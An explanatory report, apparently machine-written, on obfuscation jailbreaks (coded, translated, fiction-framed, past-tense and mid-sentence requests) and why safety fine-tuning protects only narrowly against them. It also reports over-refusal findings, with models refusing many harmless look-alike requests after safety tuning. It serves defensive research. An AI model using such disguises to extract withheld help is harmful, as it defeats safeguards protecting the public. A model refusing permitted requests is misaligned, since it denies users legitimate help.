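# Defences against disguised requests to language models: what safety training would need to cover

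## How disguised requests escape safety training

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model to give help that its safeguards should withhold. An obfuscation jailbreak does this by disguising the request, the answer or both. For example, the user might recast a request that the model would refuse as a code, a word puzzle, a passage in another language or part of an ordinary-looking task. The model must still understand the disguised text to give a useful answer, which limits the disguises an attacker can use.

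Developers have tried several defences, from training on disguised examples to separate classifiers that check the conversation. They have to build each defence from a finite set of disguises, but people can invent new ones indefinitely.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The model gets most of its knowledge from this stage, including knowledge of foreign languages, codes and puzzles, and whatever the text contains about weapons or fraud. A pretrained model continues text and has no particular habit of refusing anything.

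Post-training turns a pretrained language model into an assistant. Developers first use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate good responses to sample prompts. They then usually train it on preferences, using a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt to shift the model towards the preferred one. When the prompt is harmful, the preferred response is typically a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer. Safety training is the stage in which the model learns which requests to refuse and how to answer the rest safely. The example requests and responses used in this stage make up the safety corpus.

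Pretraining uses far more data than post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison because it gives the whole recipe for a family of open models. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then post-trained with supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stages before post-training took about 47 days and post-training about nine. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the family's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the pretraining text. Most of that data has nothing to do with safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces the mixture, reports 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs, largely chat, mathematics and instruction following. Of these, 10,957 examples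 and 2,203 pairs come from a safety set called CoCoNot.

### Two families of disguise

A word-game jailbreak disguises the words of a request with a code, a puzzle or a spelling rule. In a harmless example, a user who wants a bread recipe asks how to bake a loaf of "daerb", which is "bread" spelled backwards. A filter that searches for the word "bread" would miss this request, though any reader who spots the reversal can supply the recipe.

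A context-shifting jailbreak keeps the request's words readable but changes the context, for instance by changing the tense or by placing the request inside a story or an ordinary-looking task. A user who wants a recipe might ask for a scene in which a grandfather teaches a child to bake, so that the model writes the recipe as dialogue.

Translation falls somewhere between the two. It changes the form of every word, yet the text stays readable to anyone who knows the language.

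Coded requests and requests framed as stories pose different problems for a defender. Coded text usually looks odd, and decoding it reveals the original request, which can then be judged. A story has nothing to decode, and a novelist could send the same words for an innocent reason, so a defence that refuses every such prompt will turn away honest users.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

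The standard account of why jailbreaks work comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who named two causes of failure.

Wei and colleagues called the first cause "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. An attacker exploits the conflict with a prompt that forces a choice between a forbidden answer and a response that training in text prediction and instruction following heavily penalizes. For example, the prompt might restrict the form of the answer in ways that leave little room for a refusal. Wei and colleagues traced this cause to the training objective itself. The reinforcement-learning objective used for models of that time included terms that kept the model close to its pretrained state, so safety competed with another goal even during safety training.

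Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's abilities generalize to kinds of input where its safety training does not. Pretraining text is so varied that a large model learns skills nobody set out to teach it, such as reading unusual encodings. Safety training data consists mostly of requests in plain language, so a model that can read an encoded harmful request may not refuse it.

Disguised requests mostly exploit this second cause, mismatched generalization. A coded request asks for the same thing as the plain request that the model refuses, and it need not add any pressure to comply. Context-shifting also involves competing objectives. A request for fiction draws on the model's training to follow instructions, and Wei and colleagues attribute the popular role-play jailbreaks of 2023 largely to competing objectives.

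Experiments by Wei and colleagues support the distinction. They tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful prompts from the two companies' safety testing, and labelled the outputs by hand. When they put the requests into a standard text encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for 3%, and its output was unclear for 91%, mostly because it could not read the encoding. Because the more capable model was less safe here, they argued that scale alone would not solve the problem, as each new ability is one more thing for safety training to cover.

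Wei and colleagues found an example of narrow safety training in Claude v1.3. Anthropic had apparently trained the model against harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed. The model even refused a harmless control question in that format. Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one other method succeeded. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training data of this or the other commercial models they studied, so they inferred the causes of all these results from the models' behaviour.

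*The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs et al., 2025) restates much of mismatched generalization as a testable property. A system is safe across two inputs with the same meaning and degree of harm, such as an English request and its translation, if a safe response to either one guarantees a safe response to the other. To succeed fully against disguise, safety training would have to make this hold for every reasonable way of restating a request, including codes, translations and changes of tense. The definition leaves out most competing-objectives jailbreaks, because they add to or change the prompt's meaning.

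Recent models differ in how safely they handle harmful requests that have been translated. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) took 200 harmful English requests and produced translated variants in 60 languages. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Instruct gave unsafe answers to none of the English originals but to 13.7% of the translated variants. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B stayed at or below 0.5% on both. Meta's Llama 3.3 did worse in English, giving unsafe answers to 13.0% of the originals and 5.3% of the translated variants. Weaker safety in other languages is therefore not inherent to language models, and developers have nearly eliminated it for plain translation in at least some of them, though English results alone would not have shown which ones.

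### What the training loss leaves open

The formula behind a common form of preference training shows where the gap comes from. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method, known as DPO. Earlier practice was to train a separate reward model on human preferences and then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model under that scheme determines the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Preferences depend on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels and one can train on the pairs directly. Three lines define the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

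$$
\begin{aligned}
\Delta(y) &= \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) \\
m &= \beta\,\bigl(\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\bigr) \\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} &= -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log \sigma(m)\bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response to it and $y_l$ the rejected one. In safety training these are usually a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer.
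- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of stored triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that normally comes from the end of supervised fine-tuning.
- $\Delta(y)$ is the amount by which the log-probability of response $y$ has risen over the reference model. It is negative if the response has become less likely.
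- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The logarithms are natural.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

The margin $m$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the refusal and away from the harmful answer.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and that, after some training, the log-probability of the refusal has risen by 10 over the reference model while that of the harmful answer has fallen by 20. The margin is 0.1 × (10 − (−20)) = 3. The logistic function $\sigma$ of 3 is about 0.953, so the loss is −log 0.953, or about 0.049. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, weights each pair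 by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. This weight has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.047, so the pair now has about a tenth of its initial influence.

A low loss has two limits as evidence of safety. The first is that the loss is averaged only over prompts in $\mathcal{D}$. If the corpus contains a request in plain English but no coded version of it, the loss can be 0.049 however the model responds to the coded version. Training on the plain request does affect other prompts, because the same parameters process all of them, and this is why models also refuse rewordings that were not in the training data. But the loss does not measure how far this effect extends.

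The second concerns responses. For each prompt, the loss depends on the probabilities of only two responses, the stored refusal and the stored harmful answer. Suppose the refusal's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the harmful answer's by 35. The margin would again be 3 and the loss again 0.049, although both responses had become less likely. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the loss does not depend on which ones. If a prompt sets a puzzle before the request, a natural reply starts by solving the puzzle. Neither stored response starts that way, so both are improbable whatever their ranking, and the loss does not specify how the reply should continue after the puzzle. *WordGame* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) makes this coverage argument, holding that preference training protects poorly when a prompt does not resemble the corpus or when neither stored response is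 a likely reply.

Although the loss does not guarantee that a trained model will refuse disguised requests, the model may still do so, depending on how well refusal generalizes in practice. Tests that fine-tune a model on coded requests measure this directly. Other training methods also differ from DPO. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses during training and a reward model scores them, so training is not limited to two stored texts. However, the prompts still come from a fixed set, and Rafailov and colleagues note that a reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on.

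### How researchers score a defence

Researchers usually measure a defence by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, as scored by a person or another model. The definition doesn't specify how many attempts the attacker gets or who decides what counts as a harmful answer, so researchers choose both.

The number of attempts matters because researchers commonly count a request as a success if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. A method that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% with 90 attempts. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) showed this effect with undisguised requests. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from 2023, 100 times each in their original wording. Every request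 succeeded at least once under one scoring method, and half did under a stricter one.

Disguised requests are especially hard to score, and the choice of scoring method can make an attack look much more or less successful than it is. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into little-used languages on three open models, in 150 combinations of request and model. The success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7% when a language model scored the answers with a written rubric, checking for refusal and then rating how specific and convincing each answer was. Translation ranked first of eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the rubric. When the researchers read 50 of the final answers, they found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. For an attack that wraps the request in fiction,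 the success rate was zero under a third method, a trained classifier, but 37.3% under the rubric.

Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, found the same instability when the judges were all language models. They ran an attack that adds an optimized string of characters to the request. Its reported success rate was 6% with one judge model and 88% with another, under the same judging instructions. Part of that difference may come from the attack runs, since the judge also guided the search for the string. They concluded that the rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. The choice of judge can also change which model looks weaker. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a rule-based judge scored one attack at 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the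 figures were 64% and 36%.

Researchers disagree about how accurate the best automated judges are. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of answers. The best, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately, agreed with people on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels and reports performance close to chance. Both studies tested the same classifier from the HarmBench test suite. It agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set, but in the other study its accuracy fell as low as 45% for some models and attacks.

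Much of the difference probably lies in which answers people labelled. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and they rated 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful. This filter removes the clear refusals that any judge gets right, so the result describes hard cases rather than a typical test run. Hard cases are also the ones that inflate a success rate, because every false alarm counts as a successful attack. Mu's second set left out refusals too, and the best system still did well there, but all the answers came from a single model. Each of the two sets also came from a team that had built one of the six systems, and the winner was one of those teams' systems. A reported rate of 5% or 50% is hard to interpret without knowing the judge, and small differences between papers mean little.

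A defence can also score well on attacks by refusing nearly everything. Researchers therefore measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, usually with prompts that resemble harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues made such prompts by replacing the dangerous terms in harmful requests with innocent ones and keeping the rest of the wording. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to fewer than 1% of the harmful requests, translated or not, but refused 31.8% of the harmless look-alikes. Qwen3.5-27B was about as safe and refused 3.5% of the look-alikes. The true over-refusal rates may be somewhat lower, since human reviewers agreed that only 65% of the look-alikes they checked were harmless.

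Finally, the meaning of a score depends on how the test attacks relate to the defence. If they are of the same kinds as the training examples, a low attack success rate may show only that the model has learned those examples. A held-out attack is a kind that researchers keep out of training to test generalization. For example, a model trained on one code passes such a test if it refuses requests in another. An adaptive attack is a harder test because the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Success against a fixed list of old attacks, even held-out ones, is weak evidence that a defence will withstand an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although most had rates near zero in their original evaluations.

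## Fine-tuning a model on coded requests, one code at a time

If a model answers coded requests because its safety corpus contains none, the obvious remedy is to add some. A developer can take harmful requests that the model already refuses, encode them, pair each one with a refusal and train the model a little further on these pairs. This takes few resources, and repeating the original test immediately shows whether the model now refuses requests in that code. It is harder to know whether the model will also refuse requests in other codes, and an attacker can use any code the model can read.

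In *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize*, Long, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. They devised eight codes, each a simple rule for changing how a request is written. For each code, they trained a separate copy of the model on 1,110 examples. Of these, 300 were harmful requests in the code paired with refusals, 50 from each of six categories of harm in a public test set. The other 810 were ordinary questions and answers, converted by the same rule. Without them, the model could have reached a low loss by refusing everything in the code.

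### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning would adjust all 70 billion parameters for each of the eight codes. Long and colleagues instead used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small correction to them. Most of a model's parameters sit in large matrices, rectangular arrays of numbers that the model uses to compute each internal state from the one before. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices to a large one:

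$$
W' = W + s\,BA
$$

Here $W$ is an original matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, and $W'$ is the matrix the tuned model uses. $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $s$ is a constant that scales the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ usually starts as all zeros, the model's behaviour is unchanged until training begins.

The number $r$, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be, and was 16 in this experiment. Some matrices in this version of Llama are 8,192 × 8,192, so each holds about 67 million numbers. The two thin matrices used to correct one of them hold 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% as many. This makes it practical to train a separate correction for every code, and researchers often use LoRA for such experiments. LoRA is a lighter treatment than the safety training a developer gives a model before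 release.

### Results on trained and untrained codes

Long and colleagues tested each tuned model on harmful requests in all eight codes. They recruited 30 university students to mark answers as harmful or harmless, which avoids the disagreements between automated judges. On two sets of harmful requests given to the untuned model, the first code had succeeded 91% to 95% of the time and the eighth 22% to 25%.

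The table compares attack success rates before and after tuning. For the untuned model, it gives one rounded rate per code, derived from a separate test of SmoothLLM, a defence that alters the characters of a prompt. Long and colleagues list each rate under that defence and its change from the undefended rate, so subtracting the change gives the undefended rate.

| Code tested | Untuned model | Tuned on this code | Tuned on one other code |
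|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 2% | 42–51% |
| 2 | 64% | 2% | 26–37% |
| 3 | 78% | 4% | 28–40% |
| 4 | 84% | 3% | 23–29% |
| 5 | 76% | 6% | 41–51% |
| 6 | 49% | 8% | 47–53% |
| 7 | 54% | 2% | 65–72% |
| 8 | 24% | 1% | 68–75% |

Fine-tuning a model on one code reduced the success rate of attacks in that code to between 1% and 8%. Attacks in codes that the model had not trained on succeeded 23% to 75% of the time. Long and colleagues conclude that the training works mainly against the code it used.

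The untuned figures, which the paper does not stress here, show that the results were more mixed. Tuning on a different code gave partial protection against the first five codes. Success with the first code fell by about half, and success with the fourth fell from 84% to between 23% and 29%. Success with the sixth hardly changed. The seventh and eighth were more effective against the tuned models than against the untuned one, and success with the eighth roughly tripled. Averaged over all eight codes, the success rate on an untrained code was about 47%, compared with 65% for the untuned model.

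The choice of training code also made little difference. Attacks in the fourth code succeeded 23% of the time after tuning on the first code and 29% after tuning on the sixth, and the other five results lie between those. The seven results for each code differ by at most 12 points. No pair of codes stands out, as some should if the model had learned to handle codes that resemble the one it trained on. It is more likely that training on any of the eight codes changed how the model treats coded text in general, and that the effect depended on the code being tested.

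The 810 ordinary questions may have caused the worsening on the eighth code. An untuned model can fail to give a harmful answer because it refuses or because it cannot follow the code, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the tests by Wei and colleagues. Hundreds of worked examples of reading and answering coded text could have made Llama better at coded text in general, including requests it could not follow before. Or the extra training may have made Llama less likely to refuse. Testing a copy tuned only on the ordinary questions would help show whether either explanation is right, but Long and colleagues report no such test.

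The researchers then trained one model on the second to eighth codes together, leaving out the first. Attacks in the seven trained codes succeeded 2% to 7% of the time, so the model could learn several codes at once. Attacks in the first code succeeded 76% of the time.

This result is strange because tuning on any single one of the seven had brought the first code down to between 42% and 51%, and more variety in training would normally be expected to help. Training on seven codes may have given the model more practice in answering coded questions, or taught it more exactly which formats call for a refusal. The result may also be a quirk of one training run. Long and colleagues held out only the first code and do not report repeated runs, so it is too early to say that training on more codes makes generalization worse. Still, the result suggests that a handful of codes may not be enough for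 the model to learn the general rule.

### A small change to a trained code

The first code inserts a fixed string of characters into the text. In their narrowest test, Long and colleagues gave the model tuned on that code requests in which only the inserted characters had changed, so a person who had learned to read one version could read the others immediately. The attack success rate was 2% with the original characters and 75%, 90%, 94% and 98% with four replacement strings.

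These rates are all higher than those of the seven other codes, which succeeded against the same tuned model 23% to 72% of the time. Long and colleagues do not give untuned rates for the four replacements, but the original version succeeded about 93% of the time before tuning, so the training seems to have given almost no protection against most of the replacements.

The ordinary questions contained the inserted characters too, so the model had to learn to separate harmful from harmless text within the code, rather than refuse whenever it saw those characters. It could do this by decoding each request and judging its meaning, or by learning which sequences of tokens appear in the harmful examples. A dangerous word with extra characters inside it becomes an unusual but consistent sequence of tokens, which a model could associate with refusal without using the word's meaning. Different inserted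 characters would produce different tokens, and the association would no longer apply. Both methods give a low loss on the training data. The results fit the second much better, although nobody examined the model's internal activity to check.

### How far the result extends

Long and colleagues acknowledge that they fine-tuned one model with one method, and that other training recipes might behave differently. They also used little data, with 300 harmful requests per code, whereas the supervised fine-tuning of the Olmo 3 models drew almost 11,000 examples from CoCoNot, only one of its safety datasets. A developer who mixed hundreds of codes into the main stage of safety training, or who started with a more capable model than Llama 3.1, might get a different result. The experiment does show that a developer can patch a code, reducing the success rate on it to 2%, and still have a model that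 answers requests in a trivial variant of the same code.

The experiment also leaves over-refusal open, because Long and colleagues do not report how often the tuned models refused new harmless questions in code. The 810 ordinary questions should have discouraged the models from refusing all coded text. According to *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), researchers usually measure over-refusal with plain prompts and coded attacks with harmful ones, so harmless coded prompts go untested. The models tested for that paper scored nearly the same on harmful coded prompts, which makes such prompts a poor way to tell the models apart. The 1% to 8% success rates in the eight-code experiment could therefore reflect good judgement within each code, a blanket refusal of it, or something in between.

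### A benchmark as an orbit

The eight codes are a small sample of the disguises available. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reason about the rest. It describes a contest between an evaluator, who looks for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and a trainer, who fine-tunes the model on whatever the evaluator finds. In each round, the evaluator sends some prompts, and the trainer adds them to the training data, perhaps with altered copies, and trains the model again. Both players make new prompts only by transforming ones they already have.

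Wang and colleagues model these transformations as a group in the mathematical sense. Applying any two members of a group in sequence has the same effect as applying a single member, every member has an inverse that undoes it, and one member changes nothing. Many codes fit this description well, since a reader must be able to undo a code to understand the message.

The orbit of a prompt is the set of all prompts that the group's operations can produce from it. If the only two operations are reversing the letters and translating between English and French, the orbit of a request for a bread recipe has four members: the English request, the French request and the reversed form of each. All four are requests for the same recipe. A test that contains only the English request covers a quarter of the orbit.

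Most published benchmarks are fixed lists of prompts. Wang and colleagues argue that a benchmark should be treated as an orbit, because a developer who has seen the list can train on it. If the model then passes, the evaluator can't tell whether the repair is real or memorized. The evaluator needs to draw new members of the orbit after training. The test with changed characters did this for the first code, and the success rate rose from 2% back to at least 75%.

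Orbits grow quickly when an attacker can combine rules. Suppose there are 20 rules for rewriting a request, and an attacker applies three different ones in succession. There are 20 choices for the first rule, 19 for the second and 18 for the third. If the order matters, the number of formats is

$$
20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840 .
$$

Training on every format with 1,110 examples each, the number used for each of the eight codes, would then take about 7.6 million examples. The whole supervised stage of the Olmo 3 recipe has 2.1 million. One more rule would bring the number of formats to 21 × 20 × 19 = 7,980, so an attacker who invents a single rule creates 1,140 new formats for the defender to cover.

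The count is only a rough guide to the difficulty. Some combinations would produce text that the model cannot read, and others might produce the same text by different routes. But the count also treats a rule that inserts characters as a single rule, when each choice of characters gives a different version. The difficulty depends most on how many formats a model learns to handle from each format in its training data. If training on each format also taught the model to handle nine others, with no overlap, 684 formats would be enough, and a few might be enough if the model learned the general principle.

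### The range of generalization

Wang and colleagues represent this quantity by a distance, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), which they call the generalization range. They place every prompt in a space where similar prompts lie close together and assume that training on a prompt protects the model against everything within $\varepsilon$ of it. The protected region and the evaluator's score are

$$
\begin{aligned}
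V_\varepsilon(D_n) &= \bigcup_{s\in D_n} B(s,\varepsilon) \\
r_n &= \frac{|E_n \setminus V_\varepsilon(D_n)|}{|E_n|}
\end{aligned}
$$

$D_n$ is the trainer's data at the start of round $n$, and $B(s,\varepsilon)$ is the set of prompts closer than $\varepsilon$ to the training prompt $s$. The protected region $V_\varepsilon(D_n)$ is the union of these sets for all $s$ in $D_n$. $E_n$ is the batch of prompts that the evaluator sends in round $n$, and the miss ratio $r_n$ is the share of that batch outside the protected region. If three of ten prompts fall inside it, the miss ratio is 0.7.

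To get exact results, Wang and colleagues study a very simple space, a circle with a circumference of 1. The evaluator starts at position 0 and moves around in steps of $1/p$, sending one prompt per round, and so has $p$ positions in all. The trainer can make altered copies of stored prompts by shifting them in steps of $1/q$. Both $p$ and $q$ are whole numbers. The critical generalization range is

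$$
\varepsilon^\star = \frac{\gcd(p,q)}{pq},
$$

where $\gcd(p,q)$ is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides both. The formula has a simple origin. Every position that the players can reach by combining their steps lies on a grid with this spacing, so two different positions are never closer together than $\varepsilon^\star$. When $\varepsilon$ is no larger than that, a training prompt protects only its own position on the grid.

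When $p=5$ and $q=3$, the critical range is 1/15, or about 0.067. The evaluator's positions, in fifteenths, are 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the trainer can shift prompts by 5 or 10. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1/15, the shifted copies are useless, so the trainer has to wait for each of the five prompts to arrive, and the miss ratio is 1 for five rounds.

Now let $\varepsilon$ be 0.08, slightly above the critical range. The trainer can finish sooner:

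1. The evaluator sends position 0. It is unprotected, and the trainer adds it to the data.
2. The evaluator sends position 3, which is also unprotected. The trainer adds it and makes copies of both prompts shifted by 10, which land on positions 10 and 13. These are one fifteenth away from 9 and 12, so the model is now protected at 9 and 12 as well.
3. The evaluator sends position 6, the only one left. The trainer adds it.

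Every later prompt falls inside the protected region. The evaluator succeeds in three rounds instead of five, entirely because the generalization range is slightly larger.

Training can also take fewer rounds when the trainer's transformations match the evaluator's. If $p$ is 6 instead of 5, the trainer's shifts by a third of the circle land exactly on positions that the evaluator will use. A trainer who adds every shifted copy then covers all six positions in two rounds, however small $\varepsilon$ is. With $p=5$ and a very small $\varepsilon$, covering five positions takes five rounds. Rewriting known attacks is therefore useful to a developer when the rewrites resemble what attackers will do next, and may achieve very little otherwise.

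Real prompts do not lie on a circle, and Wang and colleagues say their proofs cover only this simplest case. Their model also treats each prompt as either fully protected or not protected at all, whereas in the eight-code experiment many untrained codes became less effective but were not fully blocked. That experiment still looks more like the case below the critical range, where the trainer has to collect attacks one by one. An automated attacker that keeps supplying new prompts during training would shorten the wait between rounds, but would not by itself enlarge $\varepsilon$.

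### Refusal and distance in real models

Wang and colleagues used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters to test the assumption that protection is local. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts from the public WildJailbreak collection. They then sampled ten replies to each of 2,999 other prompts from the collection, and a language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a compliant answer or an ambiguous one.

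To measure how far a test prompt was from the training data, they used embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize a model's internal state as it reads a text. They calculated the distance between the test prompt's embedding and the nearest training prompt's embedding, using the model as it was before fine-tuning. The table gives the refusal rates, and its last two columns are based on the embedding method that showed the strongest pattern.

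| Model | Average before tuning | Average after tuning | Nearest prompts, after tuning | Farthest prompts, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 81% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 86% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 74% | 87% | 26% |

All three models refused prompts near the training data far more often than prompts far from it. Broad damage to the models does not explain this pattern, because their scores on a general knowledge test moved by no more than two percentage points and they refused at most one of 30 harmless requests. However, none of those harmless requests were coded, so this check, like the usual tests of coded prompts, does not show whether the models refuse harmless requests written in code.

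The table shows that training on 47 prompts raised refusal by an average of 45 to 74 percentage points across 2,999 others, but much of this gain reflects how Wang and colleagues chose the test prompts. They selected 2,615 for being close to the training prompts by at least one measure, because they wanted good coverage at short distances. Only the other 384 were a random sample of the remaining collection. The average gain would probably be smaller on a test that matched the collection's mix of prompts.

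How steeply refusal falls with distance also depends on how distance is measured. With embeddings taken from the last token of the prompt, Llama's refusal rate fell from 89% for the nearest prompts to 49% for the farthest, still well above its average of 30% before tuning. For Mistral, a third kind of embedding gave only modest evidence of any relationship between distance and refusal. The fitted curves also show the refusal rate after tuning, not the increase that tuning caused, so part of the slope could come from differences in how often the models refused these prompts before tuning. The results are good evidence that protection weakens with distance in these models, but they don't support a single value of $\varepsilon$ for developers to use.

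The embedding distances may also help explain why, in the eight-code results, replacing the inserted characters undid the training more thoroughly than switching to a different code. Although the replacement looks like the smallest possible change to a human reader, it alters tokens throughout the message, which could move the message a long way in the space that determines how the model responds. This is a guess, because nobody has measured those distances for the eight codes, and the WildJailbreak prompts are mostly in readable English.

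Wang and colleagues also tested whether transformations of prompts behave like members of a mathematical group inside a model. They took six pairs of operations, in which one adds an instruction, such as a request to answer in French, and the other removes it, and estimated how each operation shifts the embeddings. When they averaged the embeddings over the prompt's tokens, the two shifts in each pair were close to exact opposites, as the theory requires, in the first layer of all seven models and the last layer of five. When they used only the last token's embedding, this pattern did not hold in the last layer of five of the seven. They also tried a code that undoes itself when applied twice. The fitted operation scored about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the score expected from a random operation and 1 means that the operation undoes itself exactly. The group structure therefore describes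 what an attacker does to the text reasonably well, but is less accurate as a description of how a model represents the result.

### Requests that break off in mid-sentence

Narrow learning also occurs with requests that use no code. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) examines harmful requests in ordinary words that stop before the end of a sentence, often with a phrase that leads into an answer. A model trained to predict text tends to finish the sentence, and may give harmful information in doing so. The attack draws on competing objectives, because a refusal mid-sentence is an unlikely continuation. Kim and colleagues found that refusals usually appeared only after the sentence was complete.

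Researchers tried to remove the weakness from Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it with LoRA on 1,000 incomplete harmful requests, each paired with an immediate refusal. The training requests had three kinds of ending, and the test included those three and seven others.

The model clearly improved on only one of the three kinds it was trained on and changed little on the other two. This is a worse result than in the eight-code experiment, where training at least worked on the code it used. Among the seven untrained kinds, the model improved on one and became more vulnerable to most of the others, though many of the changes were small. It also improved more on complete requests than on the incomplete ones it had trained on.

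Kim and colleagues explain this as shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a superficial cue that happens to predict the right response. The ending that improved was a distinctive phrase, which the model could easily use as a cue for refusal. The endings that did not improve are common in harmless writing, so they are weak evidence of whether a request is dangerous. Shortcut learning would also explain the poor transfer, since a model that relies on one phrase cannot use that cue when the phrase is absent. Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

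The absolute success rates in this study are probably too high. The automated judge gave each answer a harm score from 0 to 1, and Kim and colleagues counted any score above 0 as a successful attack. On one set of answers from Llama, the attack success rate was 63.3% according to the judge and 47.1% according to human reviewers. This affects the comparison before and after tuning less, because the same judge scored both.

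The weakness also depends on how the prompt is formatted. When Kim and colleagues sent Llama bare text, incomplete requests succeeded 57.9% of the time and complete ones 32.9%. In the standard chat format, which marks where the user's message starts and stops, the rates were 18.2% and 16.7%. The chat format did not help with Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-4B, where incomplete requests succeeded 65.5% of the time and complete ones 42.4%.

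Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to refuse at once made more of its answers harmful and lowered the quality of its text, although when it did refuse, it did so earlier in the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that the training conflicted with the model's usual way of staying safe, which is to reinterpret a harmful request as a harmless one and answer that. The examples of flat refusal may have disrupted this habit without teaching the model to refuse reliably. A set of refusals that helps one model therefore needs to be tested on another before a developer uses it there, and the tests need to include kinds of request that the training set leaves out.

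## Adding reworded and translated requests to the safety corpus

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) that putting a harmful request in the past tense was often enough to get an answer from the models of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered none of 100 harmful requests when they were worded directly, but it answered 74 of them when the researchers tried up to 20 past-tense versions of each.

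They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to add the missing examples. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same one-line refusal, and tested it on past-tense versions of the other 50. As in the eight-code experiment, they mixed in ordinary conversations, varying the number from run to run. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. GPT-4 judged whether each attack succeeded. The numbers of conversations in the table are calculated from the shares, and the success rate for the untuned model covers all 100 harmful requests.

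| Refusals as a share of the training mix | Ordinary conversations (approx.) | Success of past-tense requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | none | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

Every run used the same 394 refusals, so over-refusal rose from 6% to 61% as the number of ordinary conversations fell. No mix kept both over-refusal and the success rate of disguised requests low. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, about a quarter of the disguised requests still succeeded, and at 5% the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expected more data to improve this trade-off.

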